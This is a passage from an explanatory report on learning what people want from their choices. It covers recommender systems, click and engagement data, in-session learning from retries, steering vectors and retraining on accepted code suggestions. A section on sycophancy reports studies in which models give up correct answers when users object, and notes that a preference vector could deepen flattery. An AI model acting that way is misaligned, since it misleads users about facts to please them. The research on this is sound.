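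The record of an engineer's choices between bridge designs reflects the bridge's purpose only if that purpose affects which design is better. If the engineer keeps choosing designs with wide footpaths, the system could infer that many people will cross on foot. But an engineer who was only following a regulation would make the same choices. The record wouldn't show whether the pedestrians are commuters or tourists, or whether the town would still want a bridge if a ferry became cheap. Some of those wishes aren't the engineer's, since the client decided to build the bridge.

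Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards that a system learns in one environment and uses in another. If the two environments contain very different situations, the data guarantee nothing about the result, which depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Even small differences can remove the guarantee if the reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. In that case, some reward function will fit a person's behavior perfectly in the first environment and take any values we choose wherever the same action has different consequences in the second.

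Built-in tendencies can still be informative. A model trained on a large amount of human writing could make a good guess at why a town wants a bridge, but the guess would come from that writing, not from the engineer's choices.

### What can be identified, and under which assumptions

How much a complete record could identify depends on what the developer is prepared to assume and what else the record contains:

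| Assumptions and data | What unlimited choices would identify |
|---|---|
| No assumption about how people choose | What people choose in the recorded situations, but nothing about what they value |
| Noisy choice with an unknown positive β, for one person, known options and a fixed outside option | How far apart the rewards are, up to scale |
| The same, with a known β and an outside option worth the same in every situation | Differences in reward, including between situations |
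| Unobserved consideration sets that don't change with price, and demand at different prices and incomes | How much a price change costs people, but not whether they disliked a product or overlooked it |
| Anonymous choices from a mixed population that follows the noisy choice model | How often each option wins, but not the average reward |
| The same choices with response times and a shared decision threshold | The average difference in reward |

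Developers can check some of these assumptions by recording what people do after a rejection, asking a sample of users which options they noticed, or offering someone the same choice twice. But they can't use choices to check that people tend to choose what they value, because any record of choices would fit the opposite assumption equally well.

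## What recommender systems have learned from clicks and views

Shops, streaming services and social networks have been trying since the 1990s to work out what people like from what they choose. Their *recommender systems*, which pick the products, films or posts each person sees, are the longest-running test of how much choices alone can reveal. These systems have far more data than one engineer's choices among bridge designs would provide, and researchers have had time to check the results against questionnaires, eye movements and people's own opinions of what they saw.

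### From a table of views to hidden tastes

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a television service that collected no ratings. All they had was a record of the channel each set-top box was on. They arranged it as a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each programme, and each cell gives the number of times the viewer watched the programme in full. A cell can hold a fraction, so 0.7 means 70% of one showing. A tiny invented version might look like this:

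| Viewer | Detective drama 1 | Detective drama 2 | Baking show 1 | Baking show 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method turns each cell into two numbers. The *preference* is 1 if the viewer watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The *confidence* is 1 + 40*r*, where *r* is the number in the cell, so one full viewing gives a confidence of 41 and an empty cell gives 1. The empty cells have to stay in the calculation because without them the data would contain only likes. They get little weight because not watching a programme, like not copying an answer, is weak evidence of dislike.

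Next, the method gives every viewer and every programme a short list of numbers, called *factors*. With two factors each, the predicted preference is

(viewer's factor 1 × programme's factor 1) + (viewer's factor 2 × programme's factor 2)

and the method looks for the factors that minimise

the sum over all cells of confidence × (preference − predicted preference)²

Hu and colleagues add a penalty for large factors, which keeps the method from fitting chance patterns in the data. The method finds the factors by holding the programmes' factors fixed while solving for the viewers' factors, then doing the reverse, and repeating this about ten times. The technique is called *matrix factorisation* because multiplying the two sets of factors together approximately reproduces the table.

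In the example, factor 1 can come to represent an interest in detective dramas and factor 2 an interest in baking, although the system has no information about the programmes' content. Without the penalty, viewer E's predicted preference is 0.96 for the second drama and 0 for the baking shows. If the system gave every cell equal confidence, the prediction for the second drama would be only 0.49, because the fact that E didn't watch it would count as much as the fact that E watched the first.

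Other factors that mix the two interests give exactly the same predictions. A system can therefore predict what people will watch even if no single factor matches a taste that a person would recognise.

Hu and colleagues trained the method on four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. They then ranked all the programmes for each viewer and checked where the ones the viewer watched in the following week came in the list. They left out programmes the viewer had already watched, since those are easy to predict. The factor models in the table use 100 factors:

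| Method | Average position in the list (0% is the top) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular programmes first | 16.5% |
| Factors fitted to the raw viewing figures | 13.4% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.7% |
| Factors fitted to preferences, with equal confidence | 10.5% |
| Factors fitted to preferences, with varying confidence | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement over chance comes from popularity, which doesn't depend on the individual viewer. Accounting for personal tastes then roughly halves the remaining error. Raw viewing figures do badly because they measure liking poorly. For example, a viewer may watch a favourite film once and a mediocre series every week.

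People leave the television on when they fall asleep or go out, so Hu and colleagues halved the weight of the third programme after a change of channel and gave almost none to the fifth. They also found that accuracy hardly depended on viewing time, except for viewers with almost no history, although they had expected better predictions for people who watched a lot. They think the most heavily used sets probably belonged to whole households, in which case the system had learned a mixture of several people's tastes.

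### Personality and other traits

Researchers have used people's selections to predict traits that seem to have little to do with what they selected, as well as their tastes in programmes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reports a study of 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook Likes, which are public endorsements of pages for bands, brands, jokes and so on. The volunteers averaged about 170 Likes each. The researchers reduced the table of users and Likes to 100 factors, or 30 for traits with less data, and used these to predict facts from the volunteers' profiles, surveys and psychological tests.

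For traits with two values, the reported accuracy is how often the model, given one person from each group, could tell which was which. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Groups | Correctly told apart |
|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Parents together or separated before the person was 21 | 60% |

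Few of these predictions came from obvious clues. Liking curly fries, for example, was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker associations, such as an interest in Britney Spears.

The percentages don't give the chance that a prediction about one person is correct. About 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled as gay. Suppose a model with a score of 88% classifies 80% of each group correctly, which is about what such a score allows. Among 1,000 men, it would correctly classify 34 of the 43 gay men, but it would also classify 191 straight men as gay. Only about 15% of the men it classified as gay would be gay, even though the model has found a large difference between the groups.

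Personality was harder to predict than demographic facts. For the five traits that psychologists usually measure, the correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. It was highest for openness to experience, where it came close to the 0.50 correlation between scores when the same person takes the questionnaire twice.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality predictions based on Facebook Likes with the judgements of people's friends. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for friends who filled in a questionnaire about them. According to a University of Cambridge press release, the computer's predictions were more accurate than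 a colleague's with 10 Likes, a friend's or flatmate's with 70, a family member's with 150 and a spouse's with 300.

Later reviews are much less favourable to the computer. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) combined 42 studies of computer prediction and found an average correlation of 0.30. It found averages between 0.38 and 0.57 for human judges, depending on the trait. This reverses the 2015 study's ranking, although, unlike in that study, the people and computers were mostly not judging the same individuals.

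The early results also have less independent support than the number of papers suggests. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, reviewed 23 studies and found an average correlation of 0.34, but 17 of the studies used data from the same Facebook app as Kosinski and colleagues. They concluded that the predictions were too inaccurate for assessing individuals but could be useful for groups. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, used a separate sample of 601 Italians with ten years of Likes. No single topic of interest had an average correlation above 0.15 with any trait, partly because the study looked at one topic at a time and used a questionnaire with only two questions per trait.

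Perla, Maran and colleagues (2025), in *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, are the most sceptical. Across 41 studies, they estimate that digital records predict only about 5% of the variation in personality (a correlation of about 0.22). A correlation of 0.56 would correspond to 31%. They found that reported accuracy depended mainly on a study's rigour, not on the type of model or data. Advertisements tailored to the predicted personality had a negligible effect on behaviour.

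Selections reveal demographic groups well and personality weakly. All of these studies also needed data besides selections. A table of Likes can be reduced to factors without other data, but Kosinski and colleagues needed personality test results from more than 54,000 people to find out that a combination of factors predicts openness. A system with only the Likes could use the same pattern to recommend pages without needing to connect it to anything a psychologist measures.

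### Clicks depend on position

Recommenders and search engines present options in a list, and people tend to start at the top. Suppose 90 of every 100 users look at the first search result and 30 look at the third. If 30% of those who look at the first result click it, and 60% of those who look at the third click that one, the first gets 27 clicks and the third gets 18 because more people saw the first, even though the third is the better result.

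*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to study how people decide which search results to click, and compared their clicks with separate judgements of relevance. Clicks were informative but biased, so it is hard to treat a click alone as evidence that a result is good. Comparisons between results based on clicks were reasonably accurate on average. For example, someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third has probably looked at all three, so the click is evidence that the third looked better than the first two. It is poor evidence about the fourth, which they may not have reached.

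A later article, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons also hold between results from different searches when a user rewords a query. If the user ignores a page, rewords the search and clicks another page, the second page was probably more useful. A chatbot user who asks again and then copies the new answer follows the same pattern.

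If a company knows how likely people are to look at each position, it can also correct the click counts by dividing each one by that probability, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. In the example, dividing 27 by 0.9 and 18 by 0.3 gives 30 and 60, which puts the third result ahead. But this corrects only for whether people saw the options, and they may also choose things they would rather not have chosen.

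### Engagement and what people say they want

Social networks usually rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or lingering. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts using predictions of ten such actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

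Researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the second set came only from accounts the person had chosen to follow, comparing the two sets shows what the ranking added to that choice.

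The table gives the differences in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically varied:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
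| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones, so engagement is some evidence of what people want. But a gain of 0.06 is tiny for a system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour, and it came with a much larger increase in anger. On politics, people wanted the algorithm's tweets less than the newest ones. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that judged by time alone would have counted the ranking as a success on every subject.

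The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one algorithm at one point in time. It also used people's answers as the standard, but someone may say they don't want political arguments and still be glad to have read one.

### Choosing things one doesn't want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company could go wrong even if it cared only about its users' happiness. It compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

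Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If not, system 2 decides whether to stay, taking later items into account. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all. After each item there is some chance that system 2 has had enough, and later items are then worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of normative assumption is unavoidable, since behaviour alone can't establish which system's preferences are the user's real ones.

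Suppose an item is worth 2 to system 2 while it still wants more, and the time spent on any item would be worth 1 elsewhere. Each wanted item then brings a net gain of 1, and each item after that a net loss of 1. At first, system 2 wants five items on average, and each item has a 50% chance of hooking system 1, which adds one unwanted item on average. The company can lengthen sessions by making its content harder to stop watching or by making it worth watching for longer:

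| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Hooks system 1 80% of the time | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes increase session length by half, so they would look equally good in an experiment that measured only session length, even though one leaves the user much worse off and the other much better off. If the company kept making the harmful change, engagement would rise each time until items hooked system 1 more than about 83% of the time. The net value would then fall below zero, and system 2 would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

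The model is deliberately simple, and it assumes that users' system 2 can predict their future behaviour better than most people can. It still gives a reason to look at different acts separately. In the model, impulse keeps people scrolling but doesn't make them open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session.

### When recommendations change the record

A recommender's choices also affect the data it learns from next. Suppose a service lists two equally good programmes, and 70% of viewers pick whichever is on top. If programme A starts on top by chance, it will have about 700 views after 1,000 viewers, and B will have about 300. A service that ranks by views will then keep A on top. After 100,000 viewers, A will lead by about 40,000 views, which will look like stronger evidence that A is better, even though the two are equally good.

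Hu and colleagues couldn't measure this effect in the television study because they couldn't track how viewers reacted to recommendations. They point out that their test measures how well a system predicts what people will do, while a recommender is supposed to lead people to things they would otherwise miss. Their system was also much less accurate for unpopular programmes. If it recommended mostly what it could predict well, unpopular programmes would stay hard to predict.

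Field experiments, such as Twitter's tests on time spent, clearly show that ranking changes what people do. The evidence that it changes what they want is weaker. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) that changed the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that recommendations led them there step by step.

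These findings don't rule out slower feedback loops. People tend to follow accounts the ranking shows them, and writers learn to produce what the ranking promotes. Both would gradually change even the newest-first feed that Milli and colleagues used for comparison, so their audit may understate the total effect. An experiment that changes the feed for some users can't easily detect a change in what everyone posts.

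### Surveys and "do not recommend" buttons

Platforms have added ways for people to say what they want, such as surveys and "do not recommend" buttons. Milli and colleagues note that such answers are rare compared with clicks, so platforms still optimize mainly for engagement. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from the few answers they have. One approach uses engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. Another uses whether people come back later, which fits the reasoning about system 2.

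To see what a feed based on stated wishes might look like, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged and kept the ten that participant most wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, which made the feed more one-sided. The hostility that disappeared was mostly directed at the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include.

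### What carries over to AI outputs

The biases in people's behaviour carry over fairly directly to AI outputs. A user who reads the first of five chatbot answers and copies it gives the same sort of evidence as someone who clicks the top search result. A programmer who accepts a line of code to check it later is letting a quick reaction decide, as system 1 does in the model. A chatbot company that counts messages per session could mistake a user who can't get a straight answer for one who is enjoying the conversation.

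The basic method carries over to chatbots much less well. Matrix factorisation works because many people choose from the same catalogue. Viewer E gets a useful recommendation only because A and B have watched both detective dramas. Hu and colleagues note that the method can't handle a product that is new to the system, the *cold start* problem. Almost every long answer from a chatbot is new, so its column in the table would contain only one user's reaction. A developer therefore needs a reward model, which can generalise from one user's choice to an answer nobody has seen, but its mistakes generalise too. If people copy confident answers, the model can score confident answers higher on every subject.

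A catalogue also limits how far a recommender can exploit people's impulses, because the recommender can only pick from what somebody has already made. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host serving chips, but remark that the comparison begins to break down when the platform can choose from a vast amount of content, as if the host could engineer each chip to be eaten. A generative model comes closer to that kind of engineering, because it can write an output for one person and one moment.

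On the other hand, people can often check the consequences of AI outputs, whereas no later event will show that a viewer was wrong to enjoy a detective drama. If a programmer readily accepts a function that averages rainfall readings, for example, a test can still show whether it crashes in a month with no readings.

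## What a model infers from retries and rejected attempts within one session

A chatbot can respond to a rejection much sooner than a recommender system that first has to update its estimates. The model writes each reply from its *context*, the text it receives as input, which usually includes the conversation so far. A rejected answer and the user's next message can therefore change the next reply without changing the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

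What the model can learn from a rejection depends on how much of it reaches the context. Suppose the haulage company's user asks a chatbot for a delivery plan and gets one with night driving:

| What the user does | What the model receives | What the next plan can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "regenerate" | In many designs, only the conversation up to the original request | The request and chance |
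| Writes "try again" | The request, the rejected plan and "try again" | Also the fact that this plan wasn't good enough |
| Writes "try again, nothing overnight" | The same, with a reason | Also what was wrong with the plan |

In the first case, the second plan differs from the first only because the model picks its words partly at random. The company may log the click and use it for retraining, but the model has no information about the earlier plan when it writes the new one. The same is true when a user starts a new branch of a conversation, if the model receives only the messages on that branch.

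### Another sample, a ruled-out answer, or a lesson about the user

A better answer after a retry doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the user. Suppose the model proposes night plan A 50% of the time, night plan B 30%, and a day plan 20%. The user dislikes night work and rejects plan A.

If the model ignores the rejection and draws another sample, the chance of a day plan is still 20%. If it rules out plan A and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 40%, because A's probability is split between B and the day plan in proportion to their earlier chances. The model has treated the rejection as evidence against night work in general only if the chance rises above 40%.

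Researchers can separate these explanations with four kinds of control:

- Give the model the same number of fresh attempts without the history. If it does as well, the improvement came from drawing more samples.
- Ask for a different answer without any verdict on the earlier ones. If this works as well, the model only needed to avoid repeating itself.
- Test it on a new request, such as a delivery to another city, where ruling out plan A is no help.
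- Give it another user's history. If this works as well, the model has learned something about users in general.

### Training with "try again" as the only feedback

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best strategy that uses earlier attempts is at least as good as the best one that ignores them, since a strategy with access to the history can always disregard it. Real models may still use the history badly. The researchers trained a model to solve maths problems in one attempt and then let it retry. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

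They attribute repeated answers across retries to training, which concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, two independent attempts will match 82% of the time.

To fix this, they trained a model on retries. After each wrong answer, the model received only a message such as "try again". It got less reward for a correct answer on a later attempt and lost some reward for repeating itself. With five attempts per problem, it solved up to 14% more problems than a model trained on single answers, whose attempts were independent. Replacing "try again" with a blank message during training and testing lowered the peak success rate by about 8%, so the words themselves helped.

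The model didn't need to learn about a user, because "Try again" appeared only after a wrong answer and so reliably indicated an error. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, one small model's success rate within five attempts rose from 66.8% with single-answer training to 85.2% with retry training. A model that never repeated an answer would have scored 100%, because it would have reached the correct option by the fourth attempt.

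### Learning from rewards in the context

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback on some requests helps a model with others. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The researchers told it whether each guess was right and included some of its earlier guesses in the context for later questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2% on questions set aside for testing. Almost all the gain disappeared when the researchers removed or reversed the feedback, so seeing more bank questions wasn't enough.

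But this result came from a method that kept only the correct guesses. When the simplest version of the method also included the wrong ones, the model didn't learn effectively. One reason may be that a rejection provides so little information in this task. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a correct guess provides 6.3 bits, while a wrong guess rules out only one category and provides about 0.02 bits. That can't be the whole explanation, because extra information would never make an ideal learner do worse. Monea and colleagues suspect that models have to reason explicitly about their mistakes to learn from them.

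In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) got better results from failed attempts by giving the model a numerical score for each attempt and letting it try the same problem again. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts when its context contained its earlier attempts and their scores. It solved 49% with 50 independent attempts, even though a perfect checker picked out any correct answer.

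Two further controls suggest that the scores mattered. Performance fell when the researchers set every score to zero, and when they asked only for an answer unlike the earlier ones. However, GPT-4.1 had produced the scores itself, so the gain on these puzzles may reflect better use of what it could already work out. In a test more relevant to learning from a person, the model tried to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and received scores for how closely it matched them. It kept improving over 200 rounds, while independent sampling soon levelled off. A score can therefore lead a model towards something it couldn't have known, though few users would tolerate 200 attempts.

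### Inferring preferences from successive choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied preferences more directly. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one a simulated user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each of the 624 possible users has a different combination of likes and dislikes. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, so it can't succeed just by avoiding a flight the user has turned down.

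They compared the models with an ideal assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the users' actual choices | 50% | 61% |
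| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help much. These models are well behind the current ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of what today's best systems can do. Training on the ideal assistant's recommendations worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the ideal assistant is often wrong in the early rounds. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because its guesses show what a learner should conclude from incomplete evidence. The training also carried over to hotels and to online shopping, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%.

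The researchers then recruited 500 people to choose flights. The untrained models predicted these people's choices well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Most people do prefer cheaper flights, so a model can predict their choices without learning anything from them. A company that measured only accuracy could easily mistake this for personalisation. All the assistants, including the ideal one, did worse with real people than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated.

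In a follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a user's likely preferences from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked on both trained versions of Gemma but not on the untrained model, and they worked best on the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations. When the researchers inserted a different belief about the user into that version, its recommendations partly changed to match. So a model can estimate what a person wants and use that estimate within a session, but in this case, seeing the person's choices wasn't enough without suitable training.

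Users in this task always reveal the flight they wanted, which is much more informative than a bare "no". In an ordinary conversation, users can also answer questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover a simulated user's hidden preferences through conversation, though success varied a lot between tasks.

### Giving up a correct answer

A model that changes its answer when a user rejects it can also do so when the user is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

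Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The effect on accuracy depends on three numbers:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

Here *a* is the share of questions the model got right at first, *c* is the share of wrong answers it then corrected, and *k* is the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones. Qwen3-4B got 66% of the questions right at first. When it could write a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right ones to wrong ones, for a net gain of 5.7 points. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly.

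The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% in the long-reply case. Challenging a model that is nearly always right is more likely to lower its accuracy. The gain may come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge. Lee recorded the first answers without letting the models write out any reasoning, so the long reply was their first opportunity to do so. A neutral request to work through the question would be a useful control.

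Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that models rarely corrected short factual answers unless someone supplied the right one. After one request to answer again, 81 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were still wrong. Further requests fixed two of them and a fresh chat fixed none, so regenerating or simply asking again would help little. Telling the model the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. These results conflict with Lee's less than they seem to, because Tran asked for brief answers and told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong.

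*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that models were 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer when an objection named it than when the objection named no answer.

This tendency to follow the user is mostly useful for preferences. A user who writes "nothing overnight" is the authority on whether they want night driving, but not on whether a bridge on the route can carry the lorry. A model therefore has to infer whether a rejection concerns the user's wishes or the facts, because "try again" doesn't indicate which.

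Current models are better at standing by correct work when a user rejects it, but they differ widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) had students insist that correct solutions to engineering problems were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still confirmed the correct work 96.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. On problems they had solved themselves, the proprietary models rejected a correct solution 12.4% of the time overall, ranging from 1.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

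*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with an instruction to put accuracy first. All of them became less sycophantic, but seven also became colder towards users who deserved some sympathy.

### Overreading one choice and losing track of many

A model can also infer too much from a reasonable rejection. In the earlier example, a route planner assigned an 86% probability to the user disliking night work after one rejection, but the user had rejected the plan because a colleague had a better one. A model can misread "Try again" in a chat the same way, and the user may not notice that it has since dropped every night plan.

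There is some evidence that language models are prone to this kind of overconfidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models put more probability on the flight they recommended than the ideal assistant did. But the trained models' accuracy fell significantly only when three of a user's five choices were random. One stray rejection may therefore do little lasting harm if the user makes several more choices, but this doesn't help a user who rejects one plan and leaves.

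Long conversations contain more evidence, but models don't always use it well. UPSHIFT used PrefEval, a test in which a user expresses a preference and, after a long stretch of unrelated dialogue, asks something to which the preference applies. Qwen3-8B followed the preference in only 68.8% of its answers. Song and colleagues saw a related problem when a model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own creative writing. The quality levelled off and then declined, probably because the context had grown so long.

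Sycophancy can also build up over a conversation. In *FIGS*, 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply. Some of this is expected, since most replies in a long conversation aren't the first, but the share was even higher, at 99%, for the most severe failures.

### Carrying the signal into the next session

What a model infers in one conversation is normally lost when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. The system can save a note, such as "prefers daytime deliveries", and add it to the context of later conversations, as CIPHER does with the written descriptions of preferences it produces from edits. It can also store a *vector*, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity.

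*UPSHIFT* builds such a vector from the way replies change after feedback:

1. In each past conversation, record the model's internal activity during its first reply and during a reply it wrote after feedback.
2. Subtract the first from the second. The difference reflects what the user asked for, along with everything else that changed, such as the topic.
3. Average the differences over many conversations. What was peculiar to one conversation should mostly cancel out, and what the user asks for repeatedly should remain.
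4. When the user starts a new conversation, add a scaled version of the average to the model's internal activity as it writes.

The model's weights don't change, and the old conversations don't need to be in the context. On the PrefEval test, the best strength setting raised the share of answers that followed the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%.

In the main experiment, a language model played 40 simulated users, each based on a public LinkedIn profile, and held 60 four-round conversations with the assistant as each user. The researchers then tested the vectors on new topics. Another language model with the same profile compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from the steered assistant. The results are given as *Elo* ratings, a measure from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Qwen3-8B's rating rose from 1364 without a vector to 1605 with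 the best settings, which corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

Much of this gain may not be specific to the individual user. When the researchers gave five of the users vectors from other users, the users' own vectors scored only 32 to 72 points higher, depending on the settings, which corresponds to winning about 55–60% of comparisons. People probably ask for many of the same changes, such as more detail or fewer generalities, which any user's vector would capture. This gap is a better measure of personalisation than the full gain, though it comes from only five users.

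Simulated users can test whether the method recovers a consistent pattern from conversations, but not whether real people have such a pattern or would give enough feedback to reveal it. The LinkedIn profiles contained careers and biographical facts but no preferences about answers, so a language model had to guess them. The judge worked from the same profiles and may have shared the same stereotypes. A real accountant, for example, might hate tables. Real users also change their minds and give up halfway, and the difference between people and simulations in Qiu and colleagues' flight task suggests that the gain would be smaller with real users.

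A single vector also can't easily represent a preference that depends on the task, such as wanting short emails but long proofs. Developers need access to the model's internal activity to use a vector, and may have to rebuild it whenever the model changes. If a user likes flattery, the vector will presumably make the model flatter them more.

Written notes are easier for the user to check than vectors. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people the personal inferences that a language model had drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. Whether they found an inference acceptable depended on its content, how the system had produced it, whether the platform kept it and where it went. They wanted controls to stop the system from making an inference, to correct it or to limit its use. A user can correct a note that wrongly lists night driving as a dislike. If the system stored a vector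 instead, the user could delete it or reduce its strength but would have no sentence to correct.

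## Retraining on logs of what users accepted

Notes and vectors adapt a model to one user without changing its weights. Retraining a model on a company's logs does change them, so one programmer's Tab press can slightly alter what the tool suggests to everyone. Cursor's engineers have described this process for their Tab model.

### From a Tab press to new weights

Suppose a programmer has typed the first lines of a function that averages rainfall readings. The model assigns a probability to each thing it could do next, perhaps 60% to suggesting a line that divides the total by the number of readings, 10% to suggesting a different line and 30% to showing nothing. It then picks at random in those proportions. If it suggests the division line and the programmer presses Tab, the editor records an acceptance. The simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe is 0.75 for an acceptance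 and −0.25 for a rejection.

The engineers then update the model with a *policy gradient*, a method for changing a policy so that its average reward goes up:

direction of change = average of [*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *s* is the code and the cursor position, *a* is the model's action, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave that action. The symbol ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise the quantity after it fastest. Each logged action pushes the weights to make that action more likely if its reward *R* was positive, and less likely if *R* was negative. A single Tab press has a tiny effect because the formula averages over many actions.

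Suppose the model shows the same kind of line 100 times and programmers accept it 40 times. With a reward of 0.75 for each acceptance and a penalty of 0.25 for each rejection, the rewards total 40 × 0.75 = 30 and the penalties total 60 × 0.25 = 15, so training makes the line more likely. If programmers accept it only 20 times, the rewards total 15 and the penalties total 20, so training makes it less likely. The totals are equal at 25 acceptances, which is how training produces Cursor's 25% threshold for showing a suggestion. In general, if the reward is *g* and the penalty is *c*, the threshold is *c*/(*g* + *c*). Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 40%.

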